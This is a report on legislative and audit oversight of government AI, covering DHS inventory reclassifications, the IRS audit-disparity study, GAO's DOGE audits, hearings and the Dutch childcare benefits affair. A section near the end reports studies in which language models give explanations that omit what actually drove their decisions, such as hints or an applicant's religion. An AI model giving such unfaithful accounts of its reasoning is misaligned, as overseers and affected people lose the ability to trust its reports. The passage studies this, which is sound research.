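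### Waivers

An agency can waive a safeguard even for a system it accepts is high-impact. Its chief AI officer must first assess the risks of that particular system and conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons. Even if the system is secret, the agency must publish how many safeguards it has waived.

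An agency leaves less of a record when it decides that a system was never high-impact than when it seeks a waiver from the safeguards. OMB's list of reporting fields has a multiple-choice question on whether a use is high-impact, but no field for the reasons. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards quietly would therefore do better to reclassify the system.

DHS has also given its chief AI officer a broader power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the directive's own requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can issue waivers without independent review or notice to Congress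 or the public, and that the waivers never expire. Waivers must still be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, so OMB's publication rules should continue to apply when DHS waives one of OMB's safeguards, but it is not clear that they apply when DHS waives one of its own prohibitions.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. Several agencies changed their lists around that date, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label.

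DHS had a good deal to do. In January, ICE had already been using Mobile Fortify for eight months without a finished impact assessment, monitoring protocols, a fail-safe or an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguard information, but had also changed the status of several systems:

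| System | Change between January and July | What DHS disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to "determined not" | No reason; DHS erased the completed safeguard fields |
| Consular database, used to screen visa applications | High-impact to "determined not" | DHS called it an advanced search function |
| ICE's licence plate reader | Deployed to pilot | No reason; DHS erased the safeguard fields, which had all read "in progress" |
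| ICE's translation service | Not yet deployed to deployed | Supplier, risks and precautions, with a start date of June 2025 |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards, but with appeals marked "not applicable" |

Pilots that are limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards, so calling the licence plate reader a pilot removed the duty to complete them. DHS's own list gives September 2025 as the date the tool became operational, and DHS published nothing to show that ICE had cut back its use. The translation entry is more informative, but it also shows that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before DHS publicly listed it as deployed.

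ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, a predictive model that since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that it had not worked as intended.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a colleague of Bowman's, asked what had happened between April and July to the tools whose safeguards DHS had not documented. The list does not show whether DHS broke OMB's rule by running them without the safeguards, or had the safeguards in place and only published late.

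Outsiders can spot an erased field by comparing an agency's new spreadsheet with its old one, and Tech Policy Press has built a tool that compares DHS's lists. This is harder when each AI use has no permanent identifier, and OMB lets agencies remove the identifiers from the public version.

### Tools missing from the list

Finding out what a public list omits requires a second source. In October 2024, Just Futures Law and two other groups sued DHS for its records on AI, according to Just Futures Law's page *Reining in AI Surveillance*. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the records show ICE running roughly 42 AI tools internally in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23, omitting about 45 per cent. That gap is large, but smaller than Mackler implies when she writes of agencies disclosing "only a small fraction" of their tools. The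 same records show about 75 AI systems at CBP, 62 of them active. CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses, so its gap may have closed, although the counts come from different dates.

DHS may have had lawful reasons to withhold some of the 19 missing ICE tools. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) states that it covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. But the department decides for itself which uses are sensitive. EconoTimes reports that the DHS inspector general found 66 uses on the internal inventory that the department had left out of public reporting without formal justification.

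The gaps also make growth in AI use hard to measure. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* compares 67 uses in DHS's 2023 list with 158 active uses in its December 2024 list. Part of that increase probably came from DHS disclosing tools it was already using.

Even a listed system can be hard to follow. In *Five Findings from an Analysis*, Shah (2025), who directs Just Futures Law, found that DHS used the label "retired" both for tools it had stopped using and for tools it had decided were not AI. Shah wrote that DHS had shut down Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for fraud in asylum applications, by the end of 2024. In August 2026, Mackler described the same tool as already operating.

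GAO found in February that DHS's January 2026 list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. Hendrix found that the list's fields on risk management were more than 80 per cent empty. These findings can both be true, because agencies have to complete those fields only for deployed high-impact uses, and 183 of the 238 entries were not high-impact. Even with perfect compliance, at least 77 per cent of the entries would have had those fields blank, so the blanks mainly reflect how few systems the rules cover.

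In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public could not use the list to assess the risks of particular systems. GAO's finding does not refute these arguments, because it came before the April deadline and the July deletions, and because GAO had checked whether the information was present, not whether the systems worked.

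### Notice and registers in other countries

An asylum seeker could not learn from even a complete inventory that software had flagged her application. According to Mackler, training materials at the US immigration service state that applicants are not told of a flag, and officers need special authorization to raise AI findings in an interview.

Under a 2016 French law, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must tell the person affected in the decision itself. If the person asks, the agency must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used and how it weighted them. The duty covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI. Since 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void, so agencies have more reason to give the notice than to keep a public list complete. The law makes exceptions for protected secrets. France also has no compulsory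 central register that anyone could use to check how many agencies omit the notice.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal officials to complete a questionnaire before they launch a system. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, and the top two require a person to make the final decision. Departments must publish the questionnaire results, but officials answer the questions about their own systems. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid it by arguing that software was not the principal basis for a decision.

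The Netherlands has had a public algorithm register since 2022, and Britain has required central government departments to publish standard records of their algorithmic tools since 2024. Both lists depend more on government policy than on statute, and agencies have been slow to fill them. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that agencies had registered only a small fraction of the AI systems they reported to its auditors. A British parliamentary committee complained in 2025 that departments had published few records.

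### Lists compared with what is known about staff

Legislators can learn about an agency's human staff without a special register. Congress pays their salaries, so budgets show roughly how many people work in an office, and organisation charts show who is in charge. An agency could hide a model more easily than a thousand caseworkers, because its own staff may have built the model or it may have come as part of a larger software contract. An inventory entry also gives little sense of scale, because OMB does not ask how many decisions a system affects.

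Spending records could provide a similar check on the AI that agencies buy. Shah found that DHS's 2024 list was missing some contract numbers and included others that matched no order. With accurate numbers, auditors could compare the list with what the department had paid for and look for unreported tools.

Overseers know much less about how staff reach their decisions. US agencies must make many staff manuals public, but manuals leave out unofficial habits like those of the Dutch grants officials. Inventory entries rarely include the working rules either. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, on Schneier on Security, notes that most descriptions are only a sentence long. Still, if the invented benefits office listed a model that scores medical evidence, the claimants' association would know to ask for its threshold and test results, whereas it could not ask about a habit that no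 one had written down.

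## Audits of automated decisions

An auditor who finds a scoring model in an agency's inventory must still determine whether it treats people as the law requires. In the United States, most of this work falls to GAO and the agencies' own inspectors general. They developed their methods for reviewing human officials and paper files, and those methods had serious limits even before agencies adopted software.

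### How auditors check human casework

Suppose auditors visit the hypothetical benefits office before it has automated anything. They pick closed claims at random, ask experienced reviewers to decide each one again without seeing the original decision, and interview caseworkers about the claims where the two decisions differ.

The number of files auditors must sample depends on how rare errors are. If 1 per cent of files are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 files, so auditors must sample 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If one file in 1,000 is wrong, they must sample 2,995.

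Auditors can't learn much from one error. The office decides 200,000 claims a year, so an error rate of 1 per cent means 2,000 wrong decisions, and a sample of 299 would contain about three of them. If most of the 2,000 came from one team that misunderstood the rules for self-employed people, the auditors probably couldn't tell from three files. Checking every file isn't feasible. At two hours a file, the sample takes about 600 hours, and the whole caseload would take one person more than 200 years.

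Interviews can uncover what files leave out, such as a manager's spoken instruction to demand second letters. But caseworkers forget, and some have reason to give the official version.

Competent officials disagree about similar cases, so a reviewer who reaches a different answer has not necessarily found a mistake. A bigger sample does not solve this problem. In a 2017 report on disability hearings at the Social Security Administration, GAO found that judges' approval rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points, even after adjusting for differences between claimants, judges and hearing offices. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Gaps that large are strong evidence that similar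 people get different results, but they do not identify which refusals were wrong.

### What software lets an auditor do

Now suppose the office uses a predictive model and has logged the data in each claim, the score, the model version and what staff did next. An auditor can rerun a claim through the same version and check whether the score matches the log. The auditor can also run a paired test, which means changing one attribute, such as the claimant's age, and running the otherwise identical claim again. A paired test hardly works on an individual caseworker, who would remember the file. Researchers send matched fictitious applications to human offices, but they can only compare averages across many officials.

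Auditors gain the most from running the whole caseload through the model. When the office lowered its threshold from 80 to 70, 16,000 more people were sent for a second medical letter. With the old claims and the model preserved, an auditor could identify all 16,000. An auditor couldn't do the same for a new instruction to human caseworkers, because nobody can know how each caseworker would have decided under the old instruction.

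An auditor may be able to check a rule-based system almost completely by writing an independent version of the rule from the statute, running both programs on every claim and examining each case where they disagree. A predictive model is harder to check. Running it on 200,000 claims shows every claim it flags, but not which claims really had unreliable evidence. Somebody still has to investigate actual cases to find that out.

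### Racial disparity in US tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whose tax returns to audit. The study tested a whole caseload, using data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

Much of the study concerns people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS used its Dependent Database, which combines written rules with risk scores, to pick about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. No official reviews the selection by hand.

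The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so two identical returns from a Black and a white taxpayer should get the same score, and a paired test would have found no difference. To look for differences across the population, the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black.

Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in two ways. In a made-up example, two districts are of equal size. One is 20 per cent Black and has an audit rate of 1 per cent, and the other is 80 per cent Black and has a rate of 2.2 per cent. The first method weights each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, which gives a gap of 0.72 percentage points. This is correct if audits depend only on the district, but too low if Black residents are also audited more than their neighbours. The second method draws a line through the two districts'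 audit rates and extends it to places with no Black residents and places with only Black residents, which gives a gap of 2 points. This is correct if audits depend only on race, but too high if the district matters as well. If both matter, the true gap is between the two estimates. They checked that this was the case for tax audits by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

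"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of 0.54 per cent. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and claimants face more audits than most people, but this did not fully explain the gap. Among claimants, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

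To find out why, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid. Ordinary audits couldn't show this, because they covered only people the IRS already suspected. The researchers therefore relied on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which human examiners at the IRS carry out to estimate errors across the population. Federal law on measuring improper payments in effect requires the IRS to do a minimum number of these audits for the EITC.

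The researchers used these results to simulate other ways of choosing claimants to audit. A system designed to find people who had claimed too much credit, as the IRS's was, selected Black claimants more often than others. A system designed to find the most underpaid tax of any kind selected them less often, because the people who owed the most had hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. The second approach would also find more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more. The choice of target did not explain the whole gap. FedScoop reported that IRS research also pointed to outdated models and poor data on family relationships.

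A legislature can debate a target much more easily than it can debate the habits of thousands of examiners. The heavy auditing of EITC claimants was partly a political choice. It dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration offered House Republicans tougher enforcement to protect the credit's funding, though the racial disparity was not part of that deal.

### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings and said its own work had validated them. It had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it promised to test two other ways of selecting returns. According to a later report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the IRS introduced a new scoring model for returns processed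 in 2024 and developed two machine learning pilots, one meant to compete with the Dependent Database and another that looks for false business expenses. The division that handles most EITC audits also cut the number it started by 53 per cent, from 183,607 in 2023 to 86,521 in 2024.

The cut spared many people an audit but does not show that selection became fairer. If the IRS audits 3 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another and then halves both rates, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, but the first group is still three times as likely to be audited. TIGTA found that the IRS had no measurable goals for reducing the disparity and was waiting for audits to close before analysing the new model's results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects every year. Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024), a group of outside advisers, had called the changes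 promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work.

The study nevertheless measured a pattern that no individual return would have revealed, and traced part of it to a choice the IRS could reverse. Reviewing a sample of files could hardly have done either. The first version appeared in January 2023 and led the agency to change its system within a year.

### When a replay fails

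Elzayn and colleagues had the tax returns, the outcomes and help from insiders. An auditor of the benefits office might have much less. If the office logged only final decisions, the auditor can't rerun them. An AI agent needs an especially detailed log because its decision may depend on the prompt, a database it searched and a doctor's reply to its letter. Unless the office saved copies of all three, the auditor will be testing the agent on a different case.

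The model that made the decisions may also no longer be available to test. If an agency rents a language model, the supplier may have replaced the version the agency used, and results from the new version prove little about the old decisions.

Even the same version of a language model can give different answers to the same file. If an agent refuses a particular claim one time in 20, an auditor who replays the claim 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing a refusal, and needs 59 replays to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Replaying 200,000 claims 59 times each would take nearly 12 million runs, so auditors may have to go back to sampling. They could still measure the inconsistency, which nobody can do for a single caseworker's decision on a single file.

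Auditors often have no correct answer to compare a decision with. If judges differ by 46 points, their past decisions are a poor measure of who is too ill to work, and a model trained on those decisions may match them closely without being right. Official outcomes can also mislead. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the IRS generally disallows the claim, although the person may just have moved. In a 2024 audit, GAO warned that because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could select people who are likely not to reply instead of people who broke the rules.

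Secrecy can prevent an audit or only limit what the auditor can publish. The IRS told members of the Stanford-led team how it selects returns but did not let them publish details that would help people avoid an audit, so readers cannot check part of the analysis. A vendor's secrecy is worse for an overseer if the agency itself has never seen how the product works, because then even a cooperative agency cannot provide that information.

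### What public auditors have examined

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. It tested each against the same basic requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and computer security, and only three met them all. The office responsible for identity data used a purchased algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs and could not check for itself whether the judgments were correct. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where and when crimes would occur. In a wider survey in 2024, the court found that public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems.

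The Australian National Audit Office reached a similar result in a 2025 report, which found the country's tax office only partly effective in its arrangements for adopting AI. The tax office's own policy required a data ethics assessment for its AI models, but 74 per cent of those in use had no completed assessment. The IRS has comparable gaps. GAO found in 2026 that no IRS body it examined was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

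These audits mostly check whether an agency has assessed its own systems, whereas the tax study tested how a system affected people. Knowing whether an agency completed an assessment is not enough to tell whether the model is fair. But checking an agency's controls takes much less work than testing every model, and US agencies list thousands of AI uses. It is also a sensible first step, because an agency that has never tested a model probably has not kept what an outsider would need to test it.

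Audits of controls can also find systems that the public lists omit. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, compared the agency's work on AI with federal requirements. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met.

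The inspector general also pointed out that the SBA's inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it said it was expanding the company's work. SBA managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason. By July the SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers for suspected fraud totaling $10 billion. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) calls this an AI-powered crackdown.

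The SBA accepted all six recommendations, which include a process for listing every use of AI and a better way to identify high-impact uses. The inspector general will close the recommendations only when managers provide evidence that they have carried them out. None of this shows how often the model flags honest borrowers. To measure that, auditors would need a random sample of loans, including loans the model had passed, and people to investigate them.

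### GAO's audit of DOGE

The SBA was less forthcoming with GAO. In March 2025, GAO began to examine what teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could do inside the computer systems of six agencies. Senior Democrats on several congressional committees and five other Democratic lawmakers had asked for the audit. President Trump had ordered agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems, and members of Congress worried that the teams might disclose or alter sensitive data.

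The audit was about people with access to computer systems, not decisions by AI. But GAO relied on the same kinds of evidence an auditor of AI would need, such as account permissions and records of who did what.

GAO wanted to know which systems the teams could enter, and whether the agencies had enforced their own security rules. It worked for 18 months. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, could answer only part of either question:

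| Agency | Which systems DOGE could enter | Whether security rules were enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial information | Limited documents |
| Department of Education | Partial information | Limited documents |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | Limited documents |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial information | No response |
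| Small Business Administration | No response | No response |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No response | No response |

The four agencies that answered the first question reported that DOGE teams had access to a total of more than 23 systems. These systems held personal information and managed contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had, including whether their members could see personal details or change data.

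The evidence on security was equally weak. The consumer bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the rest had been trained. The Department of Education produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members. GAO noted that the department did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth.

The agencies gave several reasons for withholding records. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that the oceanic administration's general counsel doubted GAO's authority to audit for a committee's ranking member, its most senior minority-party member. The three agencies that supplied some security documents cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau complained of an undue burden. GAO replied that none of this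 reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits. Some of the agencies' concerns may have been sincere, since the records could matter in court and would describe security arrangements. But GAO must keep such material as confidential as the agency does, so those concerns do not explain why two agencies never answered.

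Two other audits, both published in April 2026, show what GAO could find out when it had the records. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) covers the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. Auditors compared the access that officials had approved with the permissions on each account, and read logs of what each account had done. They found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau had also accidentally given him the ability to create, change and delete data in one of them, but GAO found no sign that he had changed anything. GAO also found that a team member had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The bureau had fully implemented only 5 of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

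At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, sign-in logs showed that two DOGE staff did not use their accounts between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) could not verify what the accounts would have allowed the staff to do, because the board had deleted the accounts in August. The audit also did not cover an allegation, under investigation by the board's inspector general, that DOGE staff had entered the board's systems in March.

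Logs help a legislature only if the agency hands them over, and an agency with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. The Treasury bureau cooperated, and GAO published a detailed account of its failures. The SBA and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer, so GAO could report only that they had not responded, which an agency expecting a bad result might well prefer.

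## Hearings and inquiries

When some agencies ignored GAO's questions about DOGE, GAO could only report that they had, but a congressional committee can order officials to appear. If someone defies a committee's subpoena, either chamber of Congress can hold them in contempt. A witness who knowingly lies about something important risks prosecution, even if they were not under oath. Feinstein adds that witnesses have fewer protections than they would in court. For example, they cannot cross-examine one another, and the committee decides whether to honor attorney-client privilege.

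These powers belong mainly to the majority party. Normally only a committee's chair can call a hearing. Minority members may question the witnesses, but they have no formal right to hold a hearing or issue a subpoena.

A hearing puts an official's reasons on record, so that members can later compare them with what the agency did. It also embarrasses people. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) quotes a committee's chief oversight counsel as saying that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". The embarrassment is backed by the threat of a smaller budget or a new law, which only Congress as a whole can carry out. Feinstein argues that a committee whose views differ from its chamber's may therefore leave a problem alone, in case Congress responds with a law the committee would dislike.

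Much oversight happens without a hearing, because agencies usually hand over information voluntarily. A former congressional and White House staffer told Selin that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics".

### Whether hearings change what agencies do

After failed Firestone tyres caused more than 100 deaths, Congress ordered the US road safety agency to build a system for collecting data on defects. The agency was slow to do it, and a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in February 2002. The first phase was ready nine months later. Members also complained at the hearing about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but the agency still had no valid rule in September 2004. Meanwhile it had fixed a lack of peer review among its analysts, which no member had raised.

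Agencies fix some problems without a hearing and neglect others despite one, so a single problem fixed after a hearing is little evidence that hearings work. Feinstein therefore collected 14,431 "infractions", which were criticisms of agencies from 1991 to 2012 in inspector general reports, GAO lists and the editorials of two national newspapers. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within a year, and whether the criticism reappeared in the year after that. He then matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with one that did not but was similar in subject, period, press attention and the politics of the agency and committee.

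Infractions recurred in 33.3 per cent of cases with a hearing and 40.9 per cent without one, a reduction of about a fifth. Feinstein acknowledges that the matching cannot capture everything, such as how much an issue matters to donors. Committees may also choose problems that are easier to fix. He counted an infraction as recurring if critics complained again about the same agency and broad subject, so some problems may have appeared to be resolved because the critics lost interest. For the most politically prominent infractions, the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

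Ban and Hill used a more direct measure, the share of an agency's payments that are improper. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or that was for the wrong amount. Improper payments totaled $247 billion in 2022, and both parties want fewer of them. Using data from 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill compared changes in the improper share at agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with changes at agencies whose officials had not.

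The rate of improper payments tended to rise in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies looked harder for errors. It then fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and 0.17 for individual programmes. A fall of 0.2 points in a highway programme that spent $49 billion in 2021 would save about $99 million and leave nearly $600 million in improper payments. The average rate across all programmes that had to report rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite dozens of hearings and several new laws. Even the small fall after hearings is uncertain, because another statistical method showed no substantial effect.

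So hearings probably help a little when an agency can fix the problem. Ban and Hill expected slow progress because reform requires new training, technology and procedures. An automated agency might respond faster if its errors came from one faulty rule in its software, but neither study looked at automated programmes separately.

### Who can answer for an AI decision

Suppose the invented benefits office refuses an allowance to a man who dies of his illness a month later, and a committee wants to know why. If a caseworker had made the decision, the head of the office would question the caseworker and then testify. Committees seldom hear from the person who decided a case. Those who testified about improper payments were generally senior officials, such as assistant secretaries, finance chiefs and inspectors general. Automation therefore affects the committee's hearing less than one might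 expect, but it removes the person the head would have questioned. A caseworker who approved an AI agent's draft can tell the head how long he spent on it, but perhaps not why the draft treated the medical letter as doubtful.

The system's designer is often a better witness because she can explain why the office lowered its threshold from 80 to 70, what data it used and which tests it skipped. She can also explain the individual refusal if the system is rule-based, but with a predictive model she may be able to say only which factors generally raise the score. If the office built its agent on a rented language model, she can explain the prompt she wrote but knows little about how the supplier trained the model.

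The supplier knows more about the model but may know nothing about the claim or the law. It may cite commercial secrecy, though that is probably a weaker defence before a committee than in court. Hearings on a contractor can have large effects. The Niskanen Center's *Investigating the Investigators* describes how senators examined the organisation that ran the US organ transplant network and concluded that its management had led to usable organs being discarded. A 2023 law adopted many of their recommendations, the main one being to open the work to other contractors. But the senators could hold that contractor responsible for the whole service. An AI supplier may have provided only one component, and what it must disclose to the agency depends partly on the contract between them.

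The committee could also question the system itself, but nobody can put software under oath or embarrass it, so a person has to present and defend its answers as evidence. The committee's staff could rerun the claim as an auditor would, with a specialist's letter added to the dead man's file, to see whether the agent would have approved it. They would need to run it several times because the answer may vary, and so may the model's explanation, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

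### Whether a model's explanation can be believed

It would be quicker to ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could answer this correctly. The models made simple predictions, such as whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, from two to four facts. Because there were so few facts, the researchers could test every combination and find exactly where each model's answer changed.

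When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To make a house expensive enough, OpenAI's o3 in 46 per cent of cases proposed the biggest house the test allowed. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to reverse the prediction. In a task about people's incomes, asking for the smallest change cut the share of proposals that worked from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all the tasks, the models identified the smallest change 15 per cent of the time.

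In the benefits office, the first kind of answer would be true but useless, since almost any system would approve a claim with ten specialists' letters. The second kind could badly mislead a committee. If the agent answered that one more letter would have been enough, members might blame the claimant for not sending it, even though the agent would have refused him with the letter too.

Larger models seem better at identifying what would change their own decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When asked to name the key evidence first, the models made edits that looked more like the ones people would choose, but these did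 not reliably work better and often worked worse. A legislature that required AI systems to give reasons in a fixed form might therefore get more convincing explanations without getting more accurate ones.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but even this record can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. Where a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement, and Young found that different ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

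A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If the benefits office stored only the explanation it sent to the claimant, it could discard the working that mentioned the real influence.

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), is closer to government work. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, then changed one detail at a time. When they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to otherwise identical loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of its responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the model treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one application and as outweighed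 by good credit in the other. Anyone who read only one of those explanations would probably have found it sensible.

Other evidence favours explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on decisions about health, business and ethics. Five other models predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap between the predictors' initial accuracy and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, so a model seems to have some knowledge of its own behaviour that outsiders lack. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

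An AI agent's explanations can help on average and still be wrong about the one refusal that a committee is investigating. Committees can best use an explanation to decide what to test. If the agent cites a missing signature, staff can add the signature and rerun the claim many times to see whether the agent still refuses it. A committee has no comparable way to check the reasons that a human witness gives.

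### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

None of this helps if an agency withholds its records. Dutch officials did so for years during a campaign against childcare benefit fraud, and the most notorious document they kept from parliament was an ordinary memo.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount afterwards. For years it read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the cost might have to repay the whole benefit. I-CONnect's *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* describes how thousands of parents were labelled fraudsters and left with large debts over minor paperwork mistakes. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until 2019, when it began to consider whether the repayments were proportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

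Officials did much of the harm without software. In 2014 a fraud team that suspected one childminding agency stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without first finding out which families had done anything wrong. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they believed had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

The tax authority also used a predictive model to score applications and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used Dutch citizenship, or the lack of it, as a risk factor, and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff checking the applications received no explanation of the scores.

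The model influenced whom officials investigated, while the law, the courts and the officials determined what happened to a parent whose papers were incomplete. An audit of the model could therefore have revealed its use of nationality but not the ruinous repayment rule. Members could have learned of that rule by questioning senior officials at a hearing, but they would probably have missed the use of nationality unless one of them had known to ask about it.

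Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for years and received late or incomplete answers. Omtzigt persisted even after his own party joined the government in 2017. Ministers maintained that they did not have to show parliament officials' private policy advice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had wronged the families in the 2014 case and should compensate them. Parliament did not learn of the memo until late 2020.

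By then the lower house had set up an inquiry that questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), appeared on 17 December 2020. When presenting it, the committee's chairman said that the legal or political outcome officials wanted had in several cases influenced what they disclosed in answers to parliament, in responses to freedom of information requests and even in the files that courts received (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*).

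According to the trade publication Nextens, the inquiry concluded that the cabinet, two ministries, the courts, the tax authority and parliament itself had all failed, often under pressure from overheated political demands to fight fraud. This makes it less clear that better control by the legislature would have prevented the harm. The officials were at least partly doing what politicians wanted, and a system that applied the strict law to every parent without exception could have done more damage.

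The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. That day it sent parliament its formal reply, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), together with measures that included a flat-rate payment to affected parents. The resignation was a less severe sanction than it looks, because an election was due in two months anyway and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government.

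At parliament's request, the Venice Commission (2021), which advises European states on constitutional law, reviewed what had gone wrong. It found serious and systemic failings in all branches of government but thought the rule of law had eventually worked. That took more than six years from when the fraud team stopped the payments to the 300 families. A broader parliamentary inquiry into the government's anti-fraud policies reported only in February 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the Dutch lower house.

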